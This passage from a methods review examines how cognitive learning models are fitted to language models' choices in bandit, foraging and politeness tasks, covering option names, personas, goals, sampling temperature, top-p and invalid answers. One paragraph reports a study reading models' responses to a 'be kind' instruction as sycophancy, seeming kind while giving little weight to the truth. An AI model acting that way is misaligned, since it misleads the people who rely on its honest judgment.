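| Zero start, α = 0.6, β = 3 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Zero start, α = 0.2, β = 9 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Zero start, α = 0.2, β = 3, repetition ρ = 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

If a learner's values start at zero and it has no repetition term, a payoff of 0 leaves the machines' values equal. Adding a repetition term of 1.2 reproduces both probabilities exactly. A preference for a word would then appear in the fit as a habit of repeating choices. In a longer run, the preference would probably affect several parameters, because they are fitted to all the trials together.

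The two explanations make different predictions after the language model has tried Typical and won nothing. The true learner would choose Phenomenal next with a probability of 0.82, while the fit with repetition predicts only 0.23. If the language model never tries the option with the less attractive name, as happened with OLMo in the clothing story, there are no such trials, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't help tell the two explanations apart.

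The fitted model therefore needs a term for the preference. One possibility is to estimate a separate starting value for each name, in which case the preference fades with experience. After ten choices of Phenomenal with α = 0.2, only 0.05 of the initial 0.5 would remain. Another is to add a constant for the name to the softmax, which keeps the preference from fading. The model by Hayes and colleagues has a term like this for the first-listed option, and the model that Li and colleagues used for the Cambridge task has a similar one for the type of box. For Gemini 1.5 Pro it was 0.587, so with equal numbers of both types, the fitted model would choose one type 59% of the time. Their model of the Iowa task has no term for preferring a particular chest.

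Randomly assigning the names to good and bad options in each run also helps, because a preference for a name is then no longer tied to a higher payoff. But the learning model still needs a term for name preference. Without one, the preference still looks like noise, repetition or unusually fast learning, depending on the choices.

### Names that predict payoffs

Much of the difference between these results probably comes from whether the words favour a particular option. "Highest Reward" favours one directly, and a flannel shirt does when the weather is cold. Turning potions into acrobatic moves changes the theme but gives no clue about the correct recipe. *Semantic Bandits* allows a direct comparison by using random strings, which remove the clue but keep the story. With these strings, Qwen's regret was 0.15 or 0.16 in all three versions of the task, and Gemini's was 0.15.

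OLMo's regret varied with the cover story even when the option names were uninformative. It was 0.29 when the prompt described a bandit problem and 0.47 in the farm and clothing stories. OLMo also tried more options in the bandit version, 2.5 on average, perhaps because the word "bandit" is associated with exploration. Claude's improvement in the acrobatics version and GPT-4o's exceptions in the Cambridge task also show that a story can affect a model's behavior without naming the best option. For OLMo and Claude, the story seems to have changed how the model searched.

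Feedback that shows a choice was wrong can limit the effect of the names. In the alchemy game, a wrong recipe visibly fails, whereas a payoff of 25 points looks like a success until the player has seen 50 or 75. This would also explain why negative payoffs made the misleading names in *Semantic Bandits* less harmful. A stronger test would give the same language model informative and uninformative names in several stories, with both kinds of feedback, and fit a learning model that includes a preference for each name.

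## Giving the model a persona or a goal

A persona or a goal tells a language model to behave in a particular way, whereas a cover story can change its behaviour unintentionally. Researchers can therefore predict which fitted parameter a persona or goal should change. If a persona about risk changes the risk parameter and little else, the parameter seems to respond to what it is supposed to measure. If the learning rate changes too, the persona may have affected more than its author intended, or the fitting procedure may have misattributed one kind of change to another. The learning rate is confounded in either case, because a researcher who looked only at it would attribute to learning a difference caused by a sentence about risk.

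### Anxious and happy text before a bandit

The distinction is hard to apply when the added text does not obviously target any of the parameters. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 anxious, happy or neutral passages before a two-armed bandit task. GPT-3.5 had written the passages itself, three of each kind and about 100 words each, when asked to talk about something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew. The passages changed its answers to an anxiety questionnaire as expected, with average scores of 2.53 after the anxious passages, 2.03 after the neutral ones and 1.77 after the happy ones.

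GPT-3.5 then played 200 games of ten trials after each passage, at a sampling temperature of 0. The researchers fitted three weights to its choices:

P(machine 1) = Φ(w₁·V + w₂·V/TU + w₃·RU)

Φ turns the sum into a probability. V is the difference between the machines' estimated payoffs, TU is the total uncertainty about both machines, and RU is how much more uncertain machine 1 is than machine 2. The weights stand for exploitation (w₁), random exploration (w₂) and directed exploration (w₃). Directed exploration means trying a machine because little is known about it.

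After the happy passages, w₁ was 0.69 higher than after the anxious ones, w₂ was 0.99 lower and w₃ was 0.11 lower. GPT-3.5 also earned more after the happy passages. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that anxiety made it explore more. The anxious passages also led to more biased answers in a separate test of prejudices such as racism and ageism. The researchers didn't compare either set of weights with those from the neutral passages, so it is unclear which mood caused the differences.

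The weights also overlap because V appears in two terms. If the coefficients apply to the variables as written, the happy passages change the influence of V by 0.69 − 0.99/TU, which is positive only while TU is above 1.43. TU is above 3 while one machine is still untried, about 1.4 once each machine has paid out once, and lower after that. The happy passages would then make choices follow the payoff difference more closely at the start of a game and less closely later, so "less exploration" doesn't describe their effect very well.

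### Risk personas in a foraging game

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used personas that do have a target. On each trial, Llama-3.3-70B chose one of nine locations. Choosing location x earned x² points (1 to 81), unless a predator attacked, in which case Llama lost 10 points. Attacks were more likely at locations worth more points, and one of the two predators was more dangerous, but Llama had to learn the odds from experience. Each agent, meaning one run of Llama with its own history, played 120 trials alone and then, in the main experiment, 60 with a partner.

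The fitted model keeps an estimate V(x) of how safe each location is, which starts at 1 for location 1 and falls evenly to 0.11 for location 9. After each outcome, the estimate for the chosen location moves by a fraction of the prediction error. This fraction is α/√t on the t-th encounter with a predator, so a fitted α of 0.71 means an actual rate of only 0.14 on the 25th encounter. A location d steps away moves by γ^d times as much, which makes γ a measure of generalisation. The value of a location is

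Q(x) = V(x)·(x²)^θ − (1 − V(x))·10^θ

At θ = 1 the chooser decides by average payoff, and a lower θ makes it more cautious. With the starting safety estimates, location 2 has the highest value at θ = 0.33, location 5 at θ = 0.70, location 6 at θ = 1 and location 7 at θ = 1.40. The researchers rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1 and fixed the inverse temperature at 5 instead of fitting it.

Without a persona, Llama's average parameters were fairly close to those of 764 people, but its agents varied much less in their attitude to risk. The standard deviation of θ was 0.19, compared with 0.33 in people. The researchers wanted partners who disagreed about risk, so they wrote eight personas and tested each on 50 agents. Most personas combined an attitude to risk with an intention for risky choices, and none mentioned the game.

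| Persona, in paraphrase | θ | α | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise, so take the sure option | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Risks are generally unwise, so lean towards safety | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The highest average payoff is best, so weigh gains and losses evenly (used as "averse") | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Fair risks are worth taking, but only when they pay off on balance | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
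| Risk and safety matter about equally (used as "neutral") | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Risks are generally worthwhile and manageable, so lean towards boldness (used as "risky") | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile, so lean towards boldness | 1.43 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Risks for a larger reward are worthwhile and manageable, so be bold | 1.46 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| No persona (100 agents) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
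| People | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The fitted risk parameter, θ, closely followed the order of the personas. Across five personas, from the most cautious to the boldest, the rank correlation between persona and θ was 0.94. However, the value of θ did not match the instructions in the persona labelled "averse". Those instructions tell the agent to seek the highest average payoff, with no preference for or against risk, which corresponds to θ = 1 in this model, but the fitted value was 0.33. In the main experiment, agents with this persona earned 7.7 points per trial on their own, about half the 14.7 points earned by agents with the "risky" persona. The label "averse" therefore describes how Llama behaved when given the text, rather than what the text says.

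Some changes of persona also changed the other two parameters, α and γ. Between the "averse" and "neutral" personas, the risk parameter θ doubled while α and γ hardly moved, as expected if the change affected only risk. Between "neutral" and "risky", θ doubled again, but α and γ both fell by about half. The "neutral" persona was a sentence about risk, yet compared with no persona it left θ almost unchanged (0.70 against 0.65) and raised α from 0.71 to 0.89 and γ from 0.46 to 0.71. Both increases were at least four standard errors.

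The low α and γ under bold personas may be better explained by the fit than by Llama learning less from attacks. An agent that stays far out whatever happens shows little sign of learning, and the fit can account for that with a low α. Because the inverse temperature is fixed, a persona that makes choices more consistent must also change some other parameter. A real drop in learning is still possible, since two of the three personas describe an agent that feels able to handle risk, and such an agent could reasonably be less affected by a bad outcome. But the persona about moderate risks has no such clause, and its α and γ were just as low. A recovery test could help by simulating bold agents with θ = 1.4 and α = 0.9 and fitting their choices. If the fitted α were near 0.45, the drop would be an artefact.

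The model fits poorly for the two most cautious personas, whose agents all stayed at location 1 on all 120 trials. All three parameters came out as zero, and with those values the model gives location 1 a probability of only 0.47, because the inverse temperature can't rise to match such rigid behaviour. The safety estimate for location 1 starts at 1, so as long as no attack happens there, there is no prediction error and any α fits equally well. The fitted α of 0 is therefore not evidence of slow learning. Okada and colleagues left these two personas out of the main experiment.

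They preferred this style of persona to two alternatives, partly because they considered its effect more targeted. One alternative named the trait directly, and the other used statements based on the Big Five personality traits. In a pilot with ten agents per persona, the averages across each five-step ladder covered these ranges:

| Style of persona | Range of θ | Range of α | Range of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
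| Attitude and intention | 0.00 to 1.34 | 0.10 to 0.73 | 0.00 to 0.70 |
| Named trait | 0.00 to 1.35 | 0.20 to 0.95 | 0.00 to 0.70 |
| Big Five | 0.07 to 0.92 | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.74 |

The chosen style moved θ much further than the Big Five statements did, but it also moved α further, and γ by nearly as much. There is therefore little sign that it affected θ more selectively.

The choice of personas also affects the main comparison with people. When agents played in pairs, the researchers fitted a social weight, which measures how much a partner's expected choice affected each agent's own. It averaged 0.21 for Llama and 0.34 for people, and the researchers concluded that Llama's agents were less influenced by their partners. But Llama's average was 0.00 in pairs of "risky" and "neutral" agents and 0.39 in pairs of "averse" and "neutral" ones. If the experiment had used only "averse"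 and "neutral" pairs, Llama's average would have been slightly higher than people's.

### Instructions to be kind or informative

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, changed the model's goal rather than its persona. Their task involves no learning, but the same question applies to the mixing weights it produces. In each scene, someone who has made something, such as a cake, asks a speaker for an opinion on it. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the language model chooses which of eight phrases, such as "not amazing", the speaker would say.

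The fitted model gives the speaker three motives whose weights add up to 1. The informational motive is to convey the true rating, the social motive is to make the listener feel good, and the presentational motive is to be seen as a certain type of speaker. A further parameter, φ, describes that type, from wholly kind (0) to wholly informative (1). The researchers told language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative rather than kind, kind rather than informative, or both. An earlier study had given people the same three goals.

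Some of the changes matched the instructions. The instruction to be informative raised φ and produced a high informational weight, while the instruction to be kind lowered both. These shifts were in the same direction as people's but considerably larger. In people, φ was 0.49 with the informative goal and 0.37 with the kind one.

When the models were told to be kind, most of the increase was in the presentational weight, although the social weight is the natural target of that instruction. The fall in the informational weight isn't separate evidence that the instruction affected weights other than its target, because the weights add up to 1 and at least one must fall when another rises. The contrast with people is more telling, as their presentational weight was lowest (0.44) under the kind goal and highest (0.62) under the informative one. Murthy and colleagues interpret the language models'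 pattern as a sign of sycophancy, in which a speaker wants to seem kind but gives little weight to the listener's feelings or to the truth.

That interpretation depends on the fit separating two motives that often lead to the same words. A speaker who wants the listener to feel good and one who wants to seem kind will both choose flattering phrases. With only eight phrases and five ratings, a shift from one motive to the other may be hard to distinguish from estimation error. The researchers concede that robust inference can be difficult in a model this complex. On held-out data, the fitted parameters had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random.

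They also rewrote the scenes so that the speaker was a third person, "I" or "you". They averaged the results for each goal over these framings, so we can't tell whether an instruction to be kind affects an assistant advising a user in the same way as a model speaking for itself. Without any goal in the prompt, φ was about 0.2 higher in the versions that reasoned before answering. That is more than the difference between the informative and kind goals in people, although the reasoning versions were also newer or different models.

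### When the instruction changes the best-fitting model

An instruction can also change which learning model fits best. This happened in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* when a chain-of-thought variant asked the language model to predict its opponent's next move, and the prediction then determined its choice.

Under the ordinary prompt in the inspection game, DeepSeek chose to work on 1.4% of trials, whereas simulations from its best-fitting reinforcement-learning model gave 66%. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 4.8% and 59%. Both language models had settled on shirking and almost never switched, so there was hardly any learning for a learning rate to describe. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of the learning models improved on a fixed probability of working. With the prediction step, DeepSeek worked on 40% of trials and the simulations gave 34%. Gemini's behaviour now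 fitted the model that allows for a player's influence on the opponent.

The instruction does not always make a language model reason in a more sophisticated way. In the study's second game, rock-paper-scissors with letters in place of the usual names, DeepSeek's choices under the ordinary prompt best fitted a model in which the player works out how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking. With the prediction step, they best fitted a simpler model in which the player estimates how often the opponent makes each move and responds to that. DeepSeek's overall score hardly changed.

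In both games, then, the model that best fit DeepSeek's play under the prompt was the one that predicts the opponent's move from past play and responds to it, which is roughly the procedure in the prompt. The inspection-game models all use η for a learning rate, but in the reinforcement-learning model it is the rate of learning from the player's own payoffs, and in the other two it is the rate of learning about the opponent's moves. A change in η between the prompts would therefore be neither a targeted shift nor spillover.

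### Where the differences between agents come from

Psychologists often study how a parameter relates to measures such as symptoms or performance across people, which requires real differences between the participants. In the inspection game, each group of language-model agents was 49 to 100 runs of one model with one prompt, and every model except GPT-5 ran at a sampling temperature of 0. The estimated variance between agents was close to zero in every group. When the researchers first fitted these groups with the same broad priors they had used for people, the group estimates were unstable.

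In people, the fitted parameters were related to behaviour as expected. Those who gave more weight to their influence on the opponent switched more often and earned more. In the language models, these relationships were weaker and only partly present, and the researchers consider them interpretable only in people. Even chance differences between runs can produce such relationships, because the estimates and the measures of behaviour come from the same choices. In rock-paper-scissors, the researchers also treated three separate runs, one against each type of opponent, as one language-model "participant".

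Giving agents different personas increases variance that would otherwise be too low. In the main foraging experiment, 200 agents had the "averse" persona, 200 the "neutral" and 400 the "risky". If each persona keeps the mean and spread of θ from the eight-persona test, θ should have a standard deviation of 0.51 across this mixture. The reported figure for all 800 agents is 0.50. About 80% of that variance comes from differences between the three short persona texts. With the "neutral" persona alone, the standard deviation would be about 0.20. A researcher can therefore match or exceed the human spread by choosing how many agents get each text.

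The same mixture also creates correlations. Bold personas had a high θ and a low α, so the two parameters should correlate at about −0.6 across the 800 agents, even if they are unrelated among agents with the same persona. In a human sample, that correlation would suggest that risk-takers learn more slowly, but here it would only reflect the spillover between personas.

Something similar may have happened in the published results. People with a higher social weight were less inclined to claim more credit for successes than blame for failures (r = −0.25). The correlation among Llama's agents was weaker, at −0.15, and almost disappeared (−0.04) when Okada and colleagues controlled for the distance between partners' choices. The correlation in people remained significant after the same correction. For Llama, the distance between partners' choices depended largely on which two personas the experimenters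 had paired.

A test–retest study would have the same problem. If each agent kept its persona, θ would probably be very stable across sessions, but this would mainly show that Llama responds to the same text in the same way. Correlations among agents that share a persona avoid the problem, although there is much less variance among such agents. Using several paraphrases of each persona would also help separate the effect of the intended attitude from that of the particular wording, as researchers do with questionnaires.

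## Changing temperature and top-p in a two-armed bandit

Decoding settings act after the network has processed the prompt, so researchers can predict their effect on a fitted parameter. If a language model answers with a single token, halving the sampling temperature should double the fitted inverse temperature β and leave the mixing weight w unchanged. Wang and colleagues varied temperature and top-p in their study of rigidity in bandits and concluded that the models' strategy hardly depended on either. However, their fit capped β at 5, and nearly every estimate was at that limit.

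### The effect of temperature on β and w

Suppose a language model's raw scores for two answers follow the hybrid model, so that the score for B minus the score for A is β₀ times the difference in value. Sampling at temperature T divides both scores by T, and the logit for B becomes

(β₀/T) · [w · planned difference + (1 − w) · model-free difference]

Fitting the hybrid model to these choices gives β = β₀/T. The temperature scales both terms in the bracket equally, so w stays the same. The learning rate also stays the same, because T isn't used to update the values. A repetition term or a preference for the first-listed option is also divided by T.

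In the worked choice from the two-step task, β was 2, w was 0.6 and the logit for B was 0.32. If those numbers describe a language model at T = 1, other temperatures give:

| Sampling temperature | Logit for B | Probability of B | Fitted β | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.6 |

This result applies to each choice given the history before it. A higher temperature also produces more varied histories, and a language model may respond to these in ways that the learning model doesn't describe. In that case, α and w could still change with T.

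Indices based on the probability of staying change with T even when w, the weight on planning, doesn't. The coefficients in the stay-probability regression are on the logit scale, so doubling T roughly halves them. A language model with a reward × transition coefficient of 0.30 at T = 1 would score about 0.15 at T = 2 and 0.60 at T = 0.5, with the same w. CogBench's planning scores are therefore comparable between language models only at the same temperature. Comparing them with people's scores is harder to justify, because people have no equivalent setting.

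### What a temperature of 0 leaves to estimate

At T = 0 the language model always gives the answer with the higher score, so its choices show only the sign of each logit. If some combination of α and w predicts every choice correctly, raising β always improves the fit and the best estimate is infinite. If no combination does, the best estimate is finite because the learning model mispredicts some choices, not because the language model samples randomly. The average β of 11 to 20 that Hayes and colleagues found at T = 0 is therefore best interpreted as a measure of how well their learning model described the choices.

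The weight w is still partly identifiable. In the worked choice, planned values favour B by 0.4 and model-free values favour A by 0.2. The language model picks B whenever 0.4w is greater than 0.2(1 − w), so a choice of B shows only that w is above 1/3. If planned values favour B by 0.1 on another trial, model-free values favour A by 0.3, and the language model picks A, then w must be below 3/4. More such trials can narrow the range if the researcher has the right values, which depend on α.

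### Temperature as noise around a utility

Economists have long used the same equation to describe choices that are partly random. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, apply it to single-token answers. In their account, the logit of a token is its utility, and sampling is equivalent to adding a random amount to each utility and taking the highest total:

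total utility = logit + T · noise

The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is standard in these models because it yields the softmax exactly. Temperature then sets the size of the noise and does not affect the utilities.

Researchers asked 12 language models to choose between investments that differed in average return and risk. The fitted utility was the average return minus a risk-aversion parameter times a measure of risk, all multiplied by a scale κ. Choices sampled at temperature T give a slope of κ/T for return and a slope of −κ/T times the risk aversion for risk. Dividing one slope by the other cancels κ and T. In the two-step task, the slopes are β₀w/T for planned values and β₀(1 − w)/T for model-free values, and dividing the first by their sum gives w, the weight on planned values.

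κ has the same role as β₀, and it varied far more between models than the preference did. All the estimates refer to T = 1. The scale ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B, a factor of nearly 40, while risk aversion varied by a factor of less than four. Running two language models at the same temperature therefore doesn't make them equally consistent.

If a provider doesn't disclose the temperature, researchers can estimate only κ/T from the choices. Buchanan and Foster also show that nearly certain choices carry little information, because a choice with probability p has a weight proportional to p(1 − p) in the estimate. A choice with a probability of 0.99 counts for about 4% as much as one with a probability of 0.5. Researchers can avoid both problems by reading the token probabilities, where a provider makes them available.

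As a robustness check, they suggest repeating the estimation at other fixed temperatures. The preference should stay the same, while the slopes should scale with 1/T. A similar check would work for w, but it needs a fit in which β is free to vary.

### Top-p with only two answers

Top-p is less predictable than temperature because it removes answers instead of rescaling their scores. When two valid answers hold nearly all the probability, one of them has at least about half, so a top-p of 0.5 usually keeps that answer and discards the other. In the worked choice, this raises the probability of B from 0.58 to 1. The exception is a near-tie in which other tokens hold some of the probability, leaving both answers below 0.5. If X has 0.48, Y has 0.46 and everything else has 0.06, top-p must keep both X and Y to reach 0.5.

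A top-p of 0.9 has a similar effect above a threshold. If the likelier answer has a probability of at least 0.9, the language model always gives it; otherwise it samples from both answers as usual. No single β describes this pattern, so Buchanan and Foster kept top-p at 1.

### Three models under four decoding settings

Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 with their two-planet task. In one version both planets had gold on 25% of visits, and in the other Planet X had it on 75% and Planet Y on 25%. Each run had 100 trials under one of four settings:

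| Their name for the setting | Temperature | Top-p | Expected effect with two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0.5 | Always the likelier answer |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.5 | Nearly always the likelier answer |
| Default-like | 1 | 1 | Ordinary sampling |
| Exploratory | 2 | 1 | Logits halved |

The first two settings differ in temperature but are almost the same test, so agreement between them is weak evidence that temperature doesn't matter. Most of the evidence must come from comparing the last two.

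When the planets were equally good, the language models tended to settle on one. With the strict setting, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of each model's runs, one planet received 80% or more of the visits. Averages across runs don't show this. At T = 1 with a top-p of 0.5, DeepSeek visited each planet on 50% of trials on average, as people do, but the standard deviation was 0.45 between runs, compared with 0.18 between people, so in most runs it must have visited one planet almost exclusively.

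The researchers then fitted a standard learning model with one learning rate, one inverse temperature and starting values of zero.

| Group estimate | Both planets 25% | 75% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.09 to 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| β, most settings | 4.998 to 4.999 | 4.991 to 4.998 |
| β, DeepSeek at T = 2 | within the range above | 4.986 |
| β, Gemini at T = 2 | within the range above | 0.93 |

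They describe the common strategy as slow learning with nearly deterministic choice. In their view, raising the temperature or top-p mainly changes how the behaviour looks, while this strategy persists.

The β estimates can't support that claim, because the researchers limited β to values between 0 and 5. The prior made every group value in that range equally likely, so estimates of 4.99 suggest that a higher β would have fitted the choices better. If β₀ is 20, the true β is 20 at T = 1 and 10 at T = 2, but the fit returns about 5 in both cases.

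DeepSeek's choices provide a better test. In every setting except the exploratory one, it switched after roughly 1% to 4% of losses once the early trials were over. Halving the logits of those rates predicts switching after 9% to 17% of losses at T = 2, and the observed rate was 15%. So the scores inside DeepSeek may well have stayed about the same, as the researchers' claim implies. But its choices became noticeably less consistent, and a fit without the limit should have shown β falling by about half.

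### Whether the limit or a missing term drives the fit

The fitted values also imply much more switching than the language models showed. Suppose a language model has stayed on Planet X, which pays 25% of the time. The value of X is then around 0.25, and the value of the untried Planet Y is still zero. With β = 5, the logit for staying is 1.25 and the predicted switching rate is 22%. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses and hardly ever after wins.

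This calculation assumes that the fit counts a find as 1 and an empty planet as 0. The prompt describes finds of 100 coins, but the paper scores failed answers as zero and reports about 25 rewards per 100 trials, which suggests 0 and 1. The estimates also suggest this coding. If a find counted as 100, the value difference would be about 25, and a β of only 0.14, far below the limit, would produce a switching rate of 3%.

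Several combinations of parameters would produce a 3% switching rate at a value difference of 0.25:

| Explanation | β | Repetition term ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Very consistent choice of the higher value | 13.9 | 0 |
| The imposed limit plus a habit of repeating | 5 | 2.2 |
| Repetition alone | 0 | 3.5 |

The fitted model has no repetition term and its β can't be 13.9, so the learning rate is the only parameter left that can account for the persistence.

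Even a chooser that learns nothing and picks the same planet on all 100 trials should produce learning-rate estimates like those of Wang and colleagues. A high learning rate would fit its choices badly, because after a few losses in a row the planet's value would fall to nearly zero and the model would predict a switch half the time. A very low rate would also fit badly, because the value would take too long to rise from zero. With β held at 5, a rough calculation puts the best-fitting learning rate at about 0.13 for a planet that gives a reward 25% of the time and 0.22 for one that does so 75% of the time. Both numbers are within the ranges they report, and they reproduce the increase from the first task to the second.

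The language models nearly always visited X first, but DeepSeek made half its visits to Y when the planets were equally good, so outcomes must have moved it away from X in many runs. The other task is less informative about learning, because X was also the better planet. DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4.1 chose X on 95% to 98% of trials with the strict setting, but a language model that started with X and always repeated its choice would have chosen it on every trial. Making Y the better planet in half the runs would have separated learning from the initial preference for X.

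Wang and colleagues take the opposite view of the limit, writing that the estimates reflect "genuine over-determinism in policy rather than a boundary-induced distortion". The language models' choices were highly predictable regardless of the fit, but it is less clear that they were predictable because they followed learned values. The researchers leave room for this doubt by suggesting that future work add terms for repetition and invalid answers, to find out whether the high β is real or comes from a misspecified model.

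Their reliability figures don't settle the question. They calculated an intraclass correlation, which compares stable differences between runs with the variation within them. It was high for the learning rate in both tasks. For β it was close to zero when the planets were equally good, and in the other task it depended on the model and the decoding setting. They attribute the near-zero correlation to the ceiling, which is plausible, since there are no differences between runs to detect when all the estimates are about 5. But a high correlation for the learning rate doesn't show that this parameter measures learning. Stable differences between runs of the same network may reflect early luck with the rewards, and a habit of repeating choices could also produce a very reliable learning rate.

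### Gemini at a temperature of 2

The one β clearly below the ceiling, 0.93 for Gemini at T = 2, is hard to explain by temperature alone. Gemini's estimate at T = 1 was close to 5, and doubling the temperature halves the logits, so β should have been about 2.5 or more. With the same decoding setting of T = 2, Gemini's β was also near 5 when the planets were equally good.

Gemini's choices did change considerably. Its average reward fell from 74.2 finds per run with the strict setting to 50.1, and it chose the better planet only 65% of the time. It switched after 51% of losses and 32% of wins. For comparison, a language model that takes the better planet 98% of the time at T = 1 should still take it 88% of the time at T = 2.

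Wang and colleagues attribute the lower reward to invalid answers, which made up around 2% of the total and which they scored as failures. But two invalid answers in 100 can directly reduce the total by at most two finds, and Gemini's fell by 24. The reported figures also don't quite agree with each other. Choosing the better planet 65% of the time should yield about 0.65 × 75 + 0.35 × 25 = 57.5 finds, seven more than Gemini got. The same calculation comes within one find of the reported reward for all three models with the strict or moderate setting. Gemini may have given far more than 2% invalid answers in this condition. Explaining the gap this way would require about 13% if the 65% refers only to valid answers, or about 30% if it refers to all of them.

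The distinction matters for β because the learning model treats an invalid answer as a choice, so invalid answers can lower the fitted β without any exploration. Suppose a language model chooses the better planet in every valid answer, and the fit counts each invalid answer as a visit to the worse one. If 2% of the answers are invalid, the fitted β would be between 5 and 8, depending on how far the zero rewards lower the worse planet's value. If 30% are invalid, it would be between 1.1 and 1.7. A small share of formatting errors can't explain an estimate of 0.93, but a large share could explain much of it.

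Invalid answers can become common quite suddenly as the temperature rises, because sampling covers the whole vocabulary. If the two valid letters had equal logits and 50,000 other tokens each had a logit 20 points lower, the other tokens would account for 0.005% of answers at T = 1, 4% at T = 1.5 and 53% at T = 2. Real vocabularies are less uniform, but Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found a similarly steep decline in valid replies when three open-weight models had to give a letter immediately. The table shows the share of valid replies in his screening tests.

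| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.25 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.6% | 97.0% | 85.4% | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 87.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 98.2% | 89.7% | not tested | not tested |

Foster dropped any temperature at which fewer than 95% of replies were valid, so none of these models would have contributed data at T = 2. At the temperatures he kept, he replaced invalid replies with new ones. Buchanan and Foster excluded invalid replies from the fit and reported their frequency separately. Either method keeps formatting errors out of the estimate of β, although the remaining answers may not be typical if some histories cause more errors than others.

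### When the language model reasons first

The β₀/T result assumes that the answer is the first token. If a language model writes out its reasoning first, temperature affects every token of that text. By the time the model reaches its answer, the text usually points to one option, and the final token is almost certain at any ordinary temperature. Choices can still vary, mainly because the reasoning leads to different conclusions in different runs. In this case, there is no simple formula for the effect of T on β.

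Foster compared immediate answers with answers given after reasoning in a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. Each choice took place in a new conversation, so the experiment involved no learning. He raised one of the first player's prizes, which shouldn't change how often that player picks each option in equilibrium. At T = 1, with the prize at its highest, Qwen chose the option with the large prize 65% of the time when answering immediately and 99% of the time after reasoning. In many replies, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single option.

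In a second task, the language model had no opponent and was told to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/4, and the other letter the rest of the time. With unequal probabilities at T = 1, Qwen gave the less likely letter in about 15% of its immediate answers, close to the 17% that the instructions called for on average. After reasoning, it gave that letter in none of 3,840 replies. Nemotron gave it in 1,450 immediate answers but only 46 times after reasoning. At the same temperature, both models' choices were therefore much less random when they reasoned first.

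Foster also varied the temperature for immediate answers. In the game, he measured how often each model gave the less common answer to a given prompt. Between T = 0.25 and the highest temperature he kept, that share rose from 9% to 31% for Qwen, from 18% to 36% for Nemotron and from 1.5% to 7% for Gemma. The formula predicts an increase, but its size depends on the logits. In the stated-probability task, Gemma always gave the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal, even at T = 1.5. Its logits there must typically have differed by more than 10, so no temperature that still produced valid answers would have made it sometimes give the other letter.

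He did not test whether temperature changes choices made after reasoning. All the reasoning runs used T = 1 or the provider's default, except for a small control at T = 0 that he used only to check the replies. Renze and Guven (2024) varied temperature with step-by-step reasoning in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, but they used exam questions. GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 questions ten times each, and its average accuracy did not change significantly between T = 0 and T = 1 (p = 0.40).

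β could have changed even though accuracy was stable. At T = 0, the answers to a given question tended to be all correct or all incorrect, while at higher temperatures they were more mixed. If the temperature is lowered to 0, a language model may always get right a question it had answered correctly 70% of the time, and never get right one it had answered correctly 30% of the time, with no change in average accuracy. A bandit study that reported only total rewards could also miss a change in consistency. Centaur's runs in the potion game at T = 0 were similarly all-or-nothing.

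Reasoning can also change the tendency to repeat choices, which may explain the fits of Wang and colleagues. In another condition, Foster showed six language models a list of their own earlier choices and asked them to reason, then pick one of two letters with equal probability. Five switched letters on 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, which corresponds to a repetition term between −1.4 and −4.6. The two-planet prompt also listed earlier choices, but the low switching rates suggest a term of around 2 or 3. The models and instructions also differed, so reasoning may not be the main cause.

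## Reading token probabilities instead of sampled answers

A researcher who can see a language model's token probabilities doesn't need to sample answers. If "X" has a probability of 0.58 after the word "Planet" and "Y" has 0.42, one run of the network gives both numbers, which thousands of sampled one-token answers could only approximate. Reading the scores before the sampling temperature divides them also avoids the β₀/T problem. But token probabilities are only one possible readout, and the same network can appear to have different preferences under different ones.

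### Five readouts of one choice

In the two-planet task, a first-token readout uses the model's probabilities for "X" and "Y" at the position where the answer should start. Other tokens always have some probability, so researchers usually divide each of these two probabilities by their sum. If X has 0.45, Y has 0.30 and everything else has 0.25, the renormalised probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40.

String scoring adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, such as "Planet X", each given the tokens before it. Longer answers tend to get lower totals, so *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also tested scores averaged over tokens and scores that correct for how probable an answer is without the question. If both answers have two tokens, averaging halves the difference between their log scores, which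 halves the fitted β and leaves w unchanged. Correcting for the answer's baseline probability could remove a constant preference for an option's name.

Most studies of learning in language models use a sampled answer, which is the letter that the program draws. The model can also write out its reasoning first, and the researcher then either samples the letter or reads its probability.

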